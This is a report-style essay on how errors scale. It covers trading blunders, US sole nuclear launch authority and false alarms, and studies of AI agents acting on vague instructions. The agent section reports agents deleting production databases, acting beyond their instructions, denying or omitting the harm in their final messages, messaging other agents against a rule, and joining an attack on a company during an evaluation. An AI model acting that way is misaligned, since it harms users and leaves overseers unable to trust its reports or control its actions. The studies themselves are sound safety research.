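| Knight Capital, 2012 | $6.65 billion of unwanted positions | Staff saw the positions at the open but took 45 minutes to stop the orders | Only by trading out of the positions at a loss | Over $460 million |
| Citigroup in London, 2022 | $444 billion entered, $1.4 billion sold | 11 minutes | Only the part not yet sold | $48 million, plus fines |
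| Citigroup's account credit, 2024 | $81 trillion, all inside the bank | 90 minutes | Yes | No money lost |
| Hawaii, 2018 | Up to 1.6 million people | About 1 minute | No, though a correction followed after 38 minutes | Fear and disruption across the state |

The size of an error is a poor guide to the damage it causes. The $81 trillion credit was about 180 times as large as the London basket but cost nothing. Knight's technician didn't enter a wrong amount, yet the firm lost almost ten times as much as Citigroup did in London.

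The harm depended on whether anyone could act before the effect became permanent, not on how quickly staff noticed the error. Citigroup took longest to notice its error, which did no harm, while the officers in Hawaii noticed theirs almost at once. The $81 trillion credit stayed correctable for hours, so catching it after 90 minutes was soon enough. At Knight and in London, a trade couldn't be corrected once it went through, and staff could only prevent the next one. In Hawaii, it was too late for most of the population within seconds.

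This is partly true by definition, since a fully reversed error can't do lasting damage. But it is still useful, because an organisation can find out in advance which of its actions it can reverse. A bank can't know which entry an employee will get wrong, but it knows whether an entry moves money between its own ledgers or sends it to somebody else. Size does matter among irreversible actions. If the London algorithm had sold shares as fast as it could, Citigroup might have sold many billions more before 09:10.

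Four cases can't establish how strong this pattern is. They differ in many other ways, two come from the same bank, and all are known because a regulator investigated or someone talked to a newspaper. They also can't be used to estimate how often such errors happen. An internal Citigroup report seen by the Financial Times listed ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024 and 13 the year before. The bank defines a near miss as a wrong amount that it manages to recover, so the list leaves out any error that ended in a loss. Banks don't have to report near misses to regulators, so nobody can work out what share of billion-dollar slips turn out to be harmless.

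These cases also don't show that automation makes errors more harmful overall. The London trader could hardly have ordered $444 billion of shares sold in two minutes without software, but software also blocked or suspended 94% of that order. The two teams monitoring it stopped none.

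## What are the risks of letting one person order a nuclear launch?

A Citigroup trader took 14 minutes to cancel a mistaken order for shares. If a US president ordered a nuclear strike by mistake, the first missiles could be in the air about three minutes later, and nobody could recall or disarm them in flight.

Knight-Boyle explains in *All the King's Weapons* that, under sole authority, the president could order the use of any of the nearly 4,000 weapons in the US stockpile even if every adviser in the room objected. In that sense, this decision has more leverage than any other in this report.

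The political scientist Peter Feaver distinguishes between the military waking the president and the president waking the military. When officers wake the president, they think they have detected an attack, and the danger is that the president retaliates against an attack that isn't happening. When the president wakes the officers, there is usually plenty of time, and the danger is a misjudged decision to strike first.

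### From warning to launch

Infrared satellites detect the heat of a large missile's engines almost as soon as it takes off. Ground stations pass the data to three command centres, including the National Military Command Center at the Pentagon, where teams judge how likely it is that the attack is real. They check the satellite data against ground radars, because a fault in an infrared sensor shouldn't also produce a false radar echo. But the radars' range is only about 3,000 miles, so they may not detect a long-range missile until roughly ten minutes after its launch.

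If the warning looks serious, officers add increasingly senior people to an emergency conference call, and eventually the president. If it looked like a massive surprise attack, they would probably call the president at once. The Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the president's main military adviser) and the head of Strategic Command, which runs the nuclear forces, would normally join too. Some of them might be unreachable, and the president doesn't have to ask for their advice or follow it.

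The president then decides whether to attack or wait. A military aide who is always nearby carries the "football", a briefcase of about 40 pounds that holds communications equipment and a book of prepared attack options. Jimmy Carter complained that the original war plans were too complicated for a quick decision, so planners cut them down to a short list. A former aide to Bill Clinton compared the list to a "Denny's breakfast menu". Planners can draw up a new option during a crisis, but only a small one if time is short.

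To order a strike, the president reads out a code from a card known as the "biscuit". The code only confirms that the speaker is the president, so a mistaken order from the president would pass this check.

The Pentagon's command centre turns the order into a coded message of about 150 characters and can send it within a minute. Launch crews check its codes against those in their safes. Each squadron of 50 land-based missiles has five crews of two officers. The crews "vote" by turning their keys, and two votes are enough to launch the missiles, so the launch would go ahead even if the other three crews refused. Land-based missiles can launch as little as two minutes after the crews receive the order, and submarine missiles after about 15 minutes.

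A missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. If the president wanted to retaliate before the warheads landed, all the steps above would have to happen in that time. Some analysts estimate that this would leave the president less than ten minutes to take in the information, review the options and decide. Ronald Reagan put it at six minutes, and wondered how anyone could apply reason at a time like that.

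### Who can question an order?

The best chance to question an order is before it leaves the command centre. General Robert Kehler, a former head of Strategic Command, told Knight-Boyle that he would have asked his own staff what was going on if a president had called without warning to ask for a strike. He would then have told the president that the military needed more information. Nothing in that situation would have forced him to hurry.

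Officers also have a legal duty to refuse an illegal order. Under the laws of war, a strike must be militarily necessary, distinguish between military targets and civilians, and not cause civilian harm out of proportion to its purpose. The Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a revised order more often than to a refusal.

But this duty gives little protection against an honest mistake, because an order can be both legal and wrong. Greg Weaver, a former nuclear planner for the Joint Chiefs, gives the example of a strike that would kill 7 million Russian civilians but save 170 million American ones. He considers that proportionate, as long as the president can show that the strike would save those Americans. If the warning of a Russian attack is false, the strike saves nobody. The lawyers would be working from the same warning as the president,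 so they would not be an independent check on whether it is true.

Missile crews are in a much worse position to judge an order, because they sit in underground bunkers or submarines with almost no information about why it came or whether the country is under attack. They can check that the message is authentic, but they have to presume that senior officers have already dealt with the order's legality. The maximum penalty for refusing a legal order in wartime is death.

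Officials have twice tried to add a check of their own. In 1974 Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger, worried by Richard Nixon's behaviour, told officers to come to him or to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger if Nixon ordered a launch. In January 2021 General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told officers in the nuclear command system to call him if an order came from Donald Trump. Neither man had the legal power to stop a launch. Milley described himself as part of the "chain of communication", not the chain of command.

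### Why one person has this power

Sole authority began as a way to restrain generals. The army issued the directive to bomb Hiroshima with the approval of the Secretary of War, and Harry Truman did not personally give the order. Leslie Groves, the general who ran the bomb project, later described Truman's part as "one of noninterference". On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki was bombed, Groves reported that a third bomb would be ready in about a week. General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, replied that it was not to be dropped on Japan "without express authority from the President". Truman told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

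In 1948 President Truman refused to let the military keep nuclear weapons because he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" deciding when to drop one. The bombs had no locks, so anyone who held one could have set it off. That September the National Security Council made the president's authority to order their use formal policy.

At first, sole authority added a check, because the military was ready to use the bomb and the president also had to agree. The argument for it changed during the Cold War, when a surprise attack might have left only minutes to respond. Today, defenders of sole authority mostly justify it as a way to launch quickly.

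Fear of a surprise attack led presidents to delegate some of their authority to launch nuclear weapons. From 1956 Dwight Eisenhower authorised certain commanders to use them in an emergency if they couldn't reach him in time. In January 1961 the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, warned John F. Kennedy that a subordinate facing substantial Russian military action "could start the thermonuclear holocaust on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place. Between 1957 and 1968, standing orders also called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president died or disappeared during an attack on the United States. Commanders following these orders could have destroyed China in response to an attack by the Soviet Union alone, or started a nuclear war in response to a conventional attack. Lyndon Johnson changed the orders in October 1968 after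 every adviser at the meeting recommended it. The last formal delegation of this kind appears to have ended in 1992.

New safeguards made it harder for anyone below the president to act alone. In the early 1960s, the Kennedy administration began fitting coded locks to nuclear weapons in Europe and required at least two vetted people to be present whenever anyone had access to a nuclear weapon. The system still requires more than one person at almost every other step, but the president alone can order a launch.

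### What presidents have done with it

*A Sobering Duty* (Kos and Gibbons, 2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, examines how each president from Truman to Biden dealt with the responsibility for ordering a nuclear launch. Most found it frightening. Eisenhower said that a briefing on the war plans "frighten[ed] the devil out of me". Nixon was "visibly horrified" to learn that the smallest attack in the main plan used 1,750 nuclear weapons.

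Several presidents were also more cautious than their advisers. In 1954, when some officials wanted to use nuclear weapons in Vietnam to help the French, Eisenhower told them, "You boys must be crazy." During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, the Joint Chiefs unanimously recommended a surprise bombing attack on the Soviet missile sites, but Kennedy chose a naval blockade.

These cases are good evidence for letting a president overrule generals, but not against requiring a second person to agree to a launch. Kennedy could still have refused to use nuclear weapons if using them had required someone else's consent.

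Kos and Gibbons conclude that no president has seriously contemplated striking first against another nuclear-armed state. How reassuring this is depends partly on what counts as serious. Eisenhower discussed nuclear attacks on China several times, but China didn't yet have the bomb. Nixon told *Time* magazine years later that he had "considered using nuclear weapons" four times as president, including during the Yom Kippur War of 1973 and over border disputes in China, which by then had the bomb. He also liked to seem more reckless than he was, an approach he called the "Madman Theory".

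The president alone can order a launch, but doesn't fully control which attack plans are available. Presidents from Kennedy onwards asked for plans smaller than all-out war. Nixon signed an order for limited options in 1974, but the plan the military produced two years later didn't include any. Civilian officials could not see how military planners chose their targets. One of them, Franklin Miller, recalled that whenever they asked, they were told they had "no need to know". Miller's team began to close the gap between presidents' requests and the military's plans only after it took over the work in 1985. For much of the Cold War, a president who wanted a limited response might have had only massive ones to choose from.

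The Pentagon is increasing the nuclear options available to the president, according to testimony by a senior official, Elbridge Colby, published in Klippenstein's *Trump's Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026). A smaller option could save millions of lives if a president is determined to respond, but it could also make a president more willing to use nuclear weapons at all. The senators in Common Dreams' *Democratic Senators Urge Hegseth to Dump 'Tactical' Nuclear Weapons Strategy* (2026) object because they fear that leaders may see lower-yield weapons as more "usable".

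Presidents also make ordinary slips and lapses. Carter reportedly left his code card in a suit that went to the dry cleaner's, and Clinton reportedly lost his for months. Gerald Ford left the nuclear football on his plane. These mistakes could not have launched a missile, but they could have delayed a response or left officials unsure who was in charge. When a gunman shot Reagan in 1981, Secretary of State Alexander Haig went on television and wrongly claimed that he was next in line after the vice president. Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger had put bomber crews on closer standby, and the two men argued about whether he had raised the national alert level.

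### False alarms

On 9 November 1979, screens at the main US warning and command centres showed a large Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked directly with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected no missiles, and after about six minutes they concluded that the alarm was false. By then, fighter planes and the president's emergency command plane had taken off, though the president was not aboard.

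On 3 June 1980 the screens again showed incoming missiles, in numbers that changed with no sensible pattern. Bomber crews started their engines. The sensors had again detected nothing, so officers called off the alert. The same thing happened three days later, and engineers traced the fault to a computer chip that cost less than a dollar.

In both years the fault lay between the sensors and the screens, so operators could check the warnings against the sensor data. The Soviet false alarm of 26 September 1983 was harder to recognise because the satellites were at fault. They reported one American missile and then four more, apparently because they registered sunlight reflected from clouds as rocket engines. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors within minutes that it was a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that he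 didn't trust the new satellite system, and that ground radars showed nothing. But the radars couldn't have detected missiles so soon after launch, so he was relying mostly on his own judgement.

Much of what we know about that night comes from Petrov's later interviews. He couldn't have launched anything himself, and nobody knows what his superiors would have done if he had reported a real attack. The popular claim that he single-handedly prevented a nuclear war is therefore uncertain.

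Deciding whether to believe a warning is a base-rate problem, like the breast cancer question that most of the students in Nairobi got wrong. Suppose, for illustration, that in a quiet year the chance of a surprise attack is 1 in 10,000, and the chance of a false alarm that convinces the warning teams is 1 in 50. An alarm is then 200 times as likely to be false as real. If a crisis raises the chance of an attack to 1 in 100, the same alarm has a one-in-three chance of being real, and waiting seems much riskier.

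A false alarm is therefore far more dangerous during a crisis than in a quiet period, even if the equipment is equally reliable. A crisis could also make false alarms more common. Knight-Boyle worries that people might suspect a cyberattack when a warning turns out to be wrong, and that leaders might assume the worst about missiles that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, since warning systems can't detect which kind a missile is carrying.

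### Can a president simply wait?

Defenders of the present system say nobody has to launch within ten minutes. The United States keeps missile submarines at sea that would probably survive an attack, so a president can "ride out" the first strike and still retaliate. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that the Biden administration confirmed in 2022 that the United States doesn't depend on launching while under attack. Some analysts also doubt that any president would treat an ambiguous warning as proof of an all-out attack. On this view, the option to launch quickly helps deter an enemy, and a president can still wait to see whether a warning is false.

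William Perry, a former Secretary of Defense, and Tom Collina argue that in practice the system pushes presidents towards launching. An enemy knows where the land-based missiles are and can destroy them in their silos, so a president who waits after a warning of an attack may lose them. Launching quickly avoids that loss, but it starts a nuclear war if the warning is false.

Weaver thinks the pressure to use the land-based missiles or lose them is weaker than it sounds when war is most likely. On an ordinary day, only some submarines are at sea and no bombers are on alert, so losing the land-based missiles would take away many of the president's remaining options. In a crisis, the military would send out more submarines and put bombers on alert, so losing those missiles would matter less. But these preparations could alarm the other side and make its leaders more likely to believe a false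 warning of their own.

The defenders are right that a president can wait, and that is some comfort. It is much less clear that a frightened president would wait, with a few minutes to decide and advisers reporting high confidence in the warning. No president has faced that choice, and staying calm is harder than planning to, as the traders who moved their own loss limits discovered.

A president who wants to strike first has more time, so the dispute is mainly about judgement. Kehler and Weaver both consider it extremely unlikely that a president could start a nuclear war for no reason. Weaver worries more about a war already under way, when he sees little protection against an erratic president. The president's legal authority is stronger then, and it is easier to argue that a strike is necessary.

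A president who is losing a war could also be tempted to take larger risks, as the traders in Chicago were after losing mornings. Slovic and McDermott (2026), in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'*, argue that the current war with Iran has made nuclear use more likely because Trump has many of the psychological characteristics that may lead to it. They are judging one man from a distance, and Trump has also said publicly of nuclear weapons that "we just can't ever use them". But the general worry applies to any leader who has staked a great deal on winning. A president with nuclear weapons could raise the stakes much further before being stopped than traders chasing losses, who eventually run out of margin.

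### Proposed reforms

Most proposals deal with either false alarms or mistaken first strikes, and do little about the other.

| Reform | Could it stop a launch on a false alarm? | Could it stop a mistaken first strike? |
|---|---|---|
| A vote of Congress before first use | No, because the president would believe the enemy had struck first | Yes |
| A second official's consent, except under attack | No, for the same reason | Yes, if the official disagrees |
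| Notice to Congress before a strike | Probably not | Only if the delay changes the president's mind |
| An end to launch on warning | Yes | No |

The Restricting First Use of Nuclear Weapons Act, which Senator Ed Markey and Representative Ted Lieu reintroduced in January 2025, would forbid a first strike unless Congress had declared war. Its supporters argue that using a nuclear weapon first is obviously an act of war, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Knight-Boyle notes that lawyers could disagree about what counts as first use, that the courts might not accept limits on how a president fights a war, and that presidents often use force without asking Congress.

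Events in 2026 illustrate the last point. Trump ordered an attack on Iran without approval from Congress, Mascaro (2026) reported in February in *War powers debate intensifies after Trump orders attack on Iran without approval*. In June both houses passed a resolution to take US troops out of the war, by 215 to 208 and 50 to 48. The war continued because the resolution didn't have the force of law, according to *Hold Fast* (The Steady State and Curlee, 2026).

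This is a bad sign for congressional control, but Congress voted on Iran after the fighting had begun, whereas the bill against unauthorised nuclear first use would require approval beforehand. The bill would also give officers a much clearer reason to refuse a launch order. At present they must judge whether a strike is proportionate. Under the bill, they would mainly need to know whether Congress had declared war.

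Other proposals would require a second official to agree. Representative Scott Peters's Nuclear First-Strike Security Act of 2025 would make the Secretary of Defense certify to Congress that a first-strike order is valid and legal. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman, two national security scholars, would also have the Attorney General certify that the order is legal, but would waive both requirements during an enemy attack.

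A discussion group convened by CSIS raised the concern that limits on the president's authority could delay a response to an imminent attack and make US threats less credible. This is a strong objection to requiring a second person's consent for retaliation, since that person might be dead or out of reach. It is a much weaker objection to requiring consent for a first strike, when there is usually time to reach someone.

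Choosing which official should hold a veto is harder. The president appoints the Secretary of Defense and can dismiss one who disagrees. Giving an unelected official a veto may also be unconstitutional. The secretary would probably hear the same briefing as the president, and so might believe the same factual mistakes. The secretary could still catch a rash decision or a misunderstanding, but might be reluctant to say so.

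Ending launch on warning would address false alarms more directly. Perry and Collina want to take land-based missiles off alert so that nobody could fire them within minutes. Weaver objects that the missiles' guidance systems were built to run continuously and often fail to restart after maintenance. He also fears that in a crisis the United States and Russia would race to put their missiles back on alert, and whoever finished first might be tempted to strike. Engineers could presumably solve the guidance problem in a new missile, but the risk of a race would remain.

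Dumbacher describes a compromise called "decide under attack". After a warning of attack, the president would order the military to retaliate at a set later time, and could presumably cancel the order if no warheads landed. She thinks the military is unlikely to adopt it because of doubts about how it would affect deterrence and allies. Feaver suggests missile defence as another way to gain time, but nobody has a system that could stop a large attack, and an enemy could respond by building more missiles.

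None of these reforms was in force by late 2026. The Congressional Research Service lists several bills, including two for a policy of never using nuclear weapons first. Another, H.R. 8902, would apply if Congress hadn't declared war, and would only require the Secretary of Defense to notify Congress before carrying out a nuclear order. Dumbacher found that few members had signed on to limits on first strikes, and she thought the bills were unlikely to advance, although 61% of Americans in one poll were uncomfortable with sole authority. In November, more than 200 organisations were still asking Congress to prevent a nuclear attack on Iran (Kyrylenko, 2026, *Coalition Urges Congress to Stop Trump From Nuking Iran*).

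Knight-Boyle concludes that sole authority may be the best available way to control nuclear weapons, partly because every alternative has drawbacks, and that only abolishing the weapons would remove the risk. But the case for sole authority is weaker for a first strike than for retaliation. Retaliation may leave no time for a second opinion, but a first strike nearly always would, so the need for speed is a poor reason to let one person order a first strike alone.

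### Keeping the decision human

In November 2024 Biden and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Dumbacher, who worked on the commitment while in government, says it echoes a safeguard in US policy. It is a political statement, with no way to check that either country is keeping to it. Congress then used the annual defence act for 2025 to make it US policy that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear decision requires positive human action.

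These rules guard against a machine starting a nuclear war on its own. The concern is realistic, since the automatic orders of the 1950s and 1960s show that people have been willing to take the decision out of a president's hands when they feared there wouldn't be time. But the rules have little effect on human error, because they keep the decision with a person who can misjudge it and don't prevent the military from using AI in warning or planning.

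Dumbacher considers false information the main risk from AI in nuclear systems. An early-warning model would need good training data, which is hard to get because real attacks are rare. Fake videos could also mislead leaders during a crisis. In either case, a human would still make the decision and crews would carry it out correctly, but the decision would be based on false information.

### What the record can tell us

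No country has launched a nuclear weapon by accident or because of a false alarm. This is good evidence that the yearly risk isn't very high, but it can't show that the risk is acceptably low.

If the chance of such a launch had been 5% every year since about 1960, when long-range missiles began to cut warning times to minutes, the world would have had only about a 4% chance of getting through the next 65 years without one. At 1% a year, that chance would have been about 52%, and at 0.1% a year, about 94%. The absence of a launch is therefore strong evidence against a yearly risk of 5%, but it does little to distinguish 1% from 0.1%. That difference matters because over a century, a yearly risk of 1% adds up to a 63% chance of at least one launch, compared with less than 10% for a yearly risk of 0.1%.

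The true risk has also changed over time, so even a perfect estimate for the past might not apply now. Equipment has improved since 1980 and the United States has ended its delegated launch authority, but more countries have nuclear weapons and cyberattacks are a newer threat. The historical record is also biased, because far fewer people would be alive to study it if a false alarm had led to all-out nuclear war. Those who study it are therefore likely to see a safer history than the risks warranted.

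Although the record contains no accidental launches, Kos and Gibbons note that the US Department of Defense has reported 32 "broken arrows", a category that covers accidents such as the loss or unintended firing of a nuclear weapon. The false alarms show that officers can catch serious errors within minutes, at least when they have other sensors to consult or good reasons for doubt. They provide much less evidence about sole authority, because officers settled all of them before a president or a Soviet leader had to decide whether to launch.

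## What happens when people give careless instructions to AI agents?

Hardly anyone will ever be able to order a nuclear strike, but anyone with a subscription can now give orders to several AI agents at once. A general could ask the president to explain a baffling order. AI agents can ask questions too, but in experiments they often guess what the person meant and act on the guess.

### How much work can one person set off?

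The most detailed figures come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a study of the company's own researchers. In October the median researcher's agent use was worth $2,400 a day at list prices, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher each day, an elevenfold increase. More than two thirds of the researchers had an average daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Some used as much as $23,000 worth a day, according to Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026). Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month* bases the estimate in its title on the value of this usage at list prices.

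Most people have far less help than this. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, found that more than 10% of users of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. But the share of individual users who had handed over at least one job that would take an expert more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first part of 2026. OpenAI employed or paid the researchers, who used its data.

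Running time is an imperfect measure of leverage, because an agent can run for a long time without achieving much. In October, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of assigned tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Some of that rise may come from researchers getting better at choosing what to delegate.

The damage an AI agent can do depends mostly on what it can reach, not on how much labour it does, because deleting a database takes one command. Measured by labour alone, an agent that does six workdays of work a day has far less leverage than Kerviel, whose position was about a million times what he could have moved himself.

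More output also means more errors unless the error rate falls to match. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling their output with AI. The average developer made 21 pull requests (proposed changes to a program's code) a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. The main estimate attributes a 1.46-fold increase to AI, and the rest may reflect other changes at the company.

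The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change (reverts) fell slightly. But He and colleagues estimate that reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold, while all pull requests rose 1.8-fold. In the formula for expected harm, the error rate may have fallen a little, but the number of decisions rose by more. Reverts also include only the errors that somebody noticed and chose to undo.

### What used to slow a careless order

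Suppose a manager tells a clerk to clear out the old customer files, meaning those of customers who left ten years ago. The clerk thinks it means anyone who hasn't ordered this year. If 10,000 files match the clerk's reading and the clerk can shred 200 a day, the job takes ten working weeks. Long before then, the clerk will probably come across the file of a customer who rang last Tuesday, or a colleague will ask where a file has gone. The clerk might even prevent the mistake by asking at the start which files count as old.

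Deleting 10,000 customer records by hand is a nuisance, but the slow pace gives people time to notice a mistake and correct it. An AI agent with access to the database could delete the same records in seconds, and nobody would have a reason to look at them one by one.

Computers had removed much of this labour before AI agents existed. In 2017 an ordinary command from an engineer at GitLab, which hosts software projects, deleted the database serving the company's customers. An agent issues many more commands than a person would, and the person who instructed it may never see the one that does the damage.

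Colleagues also ask fewer questions when there is more to read. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests tripled, but the number of human reviewers grew only by half. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer commented fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. This change may be fine for catching bugs, and the revert figures show no sign that it did harm. But an automated reviewer that sees only the code may be unable to detect that the developer asked for the wrong thing.

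### Guessing what the user meant

In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents on underspecified instructions, which leave gaps that the agent must fill. Their benchmark, UnderSpecBench, has 69 families of tasks. Most are routine maintenance jobs, such as deleting stale branches of a project or silencing an alert. Each family is based on a documented accident, a security flaw or the known behaviour of a tool.

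Within a family, the computer system and the correct action stay the same and only the wording of the request changes. Ji and colleagues varied it in three ways:

- **Intent** has four levels, from a fully stated action to a vague request.
- **Target** has four levels, from an exact name to a phrase like "the old one" that fits several objects.
- **Blast radius**, the damage that a mistake could do, has two levels. The job is either on a contained system or on a shared or production system, where the effects would spread and nobody could undo them.

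This gives 32 prompts per family, or 2,208 in total. The researchers ran them on five combinations of a model and a harness (the program that carries out the model's commands). The agents worked without asking permission for each step. Afterwards, a program compared the system with its original state to check whether the agent had done the intended job, acted on the wrong object, or gone further than necessary.

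The paper's abstract reports that 55.8 to 67.8% of runs crossed a boundary, but this counts only the runs in which the agent acted. In many others it asked a question, stopped at a plan or otherwise left the system alone. Of all scored runs, 27.0 to 46.3% crossed a boundary. The two rates rank agents differently. DeepSeek-v4 acted in 83% of its runs and crossed a boundary in more of them than any other model, yet it has one of the lowest rates among runs with an action. The share of all runs is more relevant to total damage.

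The table shows how the wording changed the results when agents acted. Each pair of figures compares the clearest or safest version with the vaguest or most dangerous one. The last two columns overlap, because an agent can make both errors.

| What varied | Did only the intended job | Touched a wrong target | Went too far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 68% → 9% | 10% → 75% | 31% → 87% |
| Intent | 51% → 29% | 32% → 50% | 47% → 66% |
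| Blast radius | 42% → 43% | 37% → 38% | 55% → 54% |

Instructions did the most harm when they didn't specify the target. Agents could often work out a vaguely described action if the target was clear, but when several objects fitted the description, they tended to pick one and proceed. Even with the vaguest targets, agents acted in about 60% of runs.

Signs of danger barely changed how often agents acted, which was in 65.5% of runs on contained systems and 64.0% on shared or production systems. This is worrying, but less clear-cut than it looks because the averages combine clear and vague requests. If someone names the exact file to delete on a production system, an agent that deletes it is doing its job, so caution is only needed when the request is also vague. Blast radius also had only two levels, so it varied less than the other two factors.

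How often an agent asked a question depended heavily on the model and the harness. Claude Haiku 4.5 asked in 38 to 45% of runs, while DeepSeek-v4 asked in under 2%. Codex-5.1-mini asked in 32% of runs in OpenAI's harness but only 11% in the OpenCode harness. Ji and colleagues suspect that OpenAI's harness gives the model a ready-made way to ask. If they are right, a developer could make agents ask more often without training a new model.

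These figures don't measure how often agents go wrong in everyday use. Only two of the 32 prompts in each family stated both the action and the target exactly, the systems were simplified copies, and the models were well behind the best ones of late 2026. There was also no human comparison. An engineer working through hundreds of requests to delete "the old one" would surely get some wrong, but would hopefully ask for clarification more than 2% of the time.

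### Rebuilding real accidents

News stories about AI agents usually describe the damage but seldom show what caused it. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) tried to find the causes by recreating the incidents. Their system, ROGUE-AI, uses AI agents to collect reports, check them against the best available source and build a harmless offline copy of each situation. It gathered 253 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. The records of 76 needed correcting, and the sources contradicted another two.

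Nearly every copy has a control, a second version meant to lack only the cause given in the report. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a customer's production database. In the copy of that accident, a user asks the agent to repair a broken search function. The program's tests share a database with the live site and wipe one of its tables whenever they run, so an agent that runs them to check its repair destroys 1,206 records. In the control, the tests use a temporary database. Current models wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions.

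The researchers built 108 replications of 96 incidents and ran five models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek at least three times in each version. Depending on the model, agents caused the reported harm in 18 to 33% of sessions with the hazard, compared with at most 1% of control sessions. A program checked the system's final state for harm, because agents often misreport what they have done. In 77 of its 136 harmful sessions, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash omitted or denied the harm in its final message.

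Wang and colleagues also report that they reproduced the harm in 89% of the replications. This figure is accurate but makes the result look a little stronger than it is, because it includes harm caused by older or weaker models or in revised versions of the replications. The five current models caused the harm in 57 of the 108 replications, or 53%. One older model repeated a mistaken $441,000 cryptocurrency transfer that none of the five made, so agents have stopped making some of these errors. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a newer model that the researchers could test on only 63 replications, caused harm in 12% of sessions, compared with 15 to 35% for the five current models on the same replications.

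These rates don't measure how often agents cause harm at work, because the replications start from situations in which an agent had already caused harm or could be made to. Comparing the replications with their controls does give strong evidence that the blamed cause matters. Seven of the replications that produced harm had flawed controls, but that is too few to change the overall conclusion.

Of the 199 incidents that qualified for rebuilding, 72 had caused harm outside a test or demonstration. Of these, 62 involved no attacker. The agent was doing its task and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a shared database or an amount in the wrong unit. Only two of the 72 involved prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent reads. Researchers who demonstrate attacks on agents concentrate on prompt injection. Defences against it are designed to detect planted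 instructions, so they can't help when the problem starts with the user's own request.

One fault can also affect many agents at once. In July 2026 OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents, some of which had impossible tasks. About 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board that one agent had opened, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Wang and colleagues recreated the first step with 70 agents. Half couldn't finish because the key each needed had gone to another agent by mistake. Eleven of these 35 asked for their key on a message board that nobody had told them to use, the first after 62 seconds. When the configuration listed a read-only page instead of the board, none of the 70 agents posted. In a separate run with a rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted anyway.

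No agent obtained a key this way, and the replication didn't include the attack. Still, sending a key to the wrong recipient is an ordinary error, and here it was enough to make agents start coordinating without permission.

### Warnings that worked

Wang and colleagues then tried to prevent the harm by changing one thing at a time. For each model, they used the 7 to 11 replications where that model had gone wrong most often, which is why the rates here are so high. They tested a rule or a safe method only in situations that included one.

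| Change | Sessions with harm, range across the five models |
|---|---|
| None | 85–98% |
| A neutral note of the same length as the warning | 83–98% |
| A safe method available but not mentioned in the task | 67–100% |
| The rule repeated in the user's message | 67–80% |
| A note stating the hazard | 58–82% |
| The safe method named in the task | 17–60% |
| A note stating the hazard and its consequence | 2–62% |

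The most effective warning appeared after every tool result and gave both the fact and its consequence, for example that the tests drop the production database. With this warning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in only one of 40 sessions. The warning reduced harm for every model, but the least responsive model's harm rate was still 62%.

Repeating the rule to an agent had much less effect. This suggests that many agents were failing to connect the danger with the next command rather than ignoring it. In transcripts from two of the models, the agent already had evidence of the hazard in 64 of 164 harmful sessions but never named the hazard in its own text before acting.

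Naming a safe method in the task helped a great deal, but the user has to know that one is needed. Someone who knows that the tests wipe the live database will probably not ask an agent to run them. A warning from the database itself would be more useful, because it wouldn't depend on the user knowing about the danger.

Some defences prevented all harm. When a simulated user had to confirm certain actions, none of the five models caused harm in 27 sessions each. But GPT-5.6-luna finished only 7 of its 27 tasks (26%) with this defence, compared with 40% without any defence. The simulated user also approved only what the task required, whereas real people often approve permission prompts out of habit.

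### Lost and damaged files

Accidents with files are common enough to study as a group. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports about coding agents from February 2024 to March 2026. Of these, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated attack, and 83 describe weaknesses without demonstrated harm. The paper's analysis of damage covers the 207 reports in the first two groups.

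Overwritten or corrupted files made up 44% of the cases, deletions 39%, and leaked secrets such as passwords 17%. In 42% of the cases, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. One agent made a mistake that people have made for decades when it tried to delete a file named ~, which also stands for the user's home directory, and deleted the home directory.

Where the reports said whether the damage could be repaired, 31% of cases were easy to fix and 29% took substantial effort. The other 40% involved permanent loss, though sometimes of only part of the work. Most users noticed the damage at once, but where the agent's reaction is known, it carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases and gave a false account in another 11%.

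An agent that doesn't recognise its own error can't help detect it sooner, so the user has to find it. The Citigroup trader who sold too many shares could see the bank's position growing on a screen, but someone who lets an agent work overnight sees none of its work until morning.

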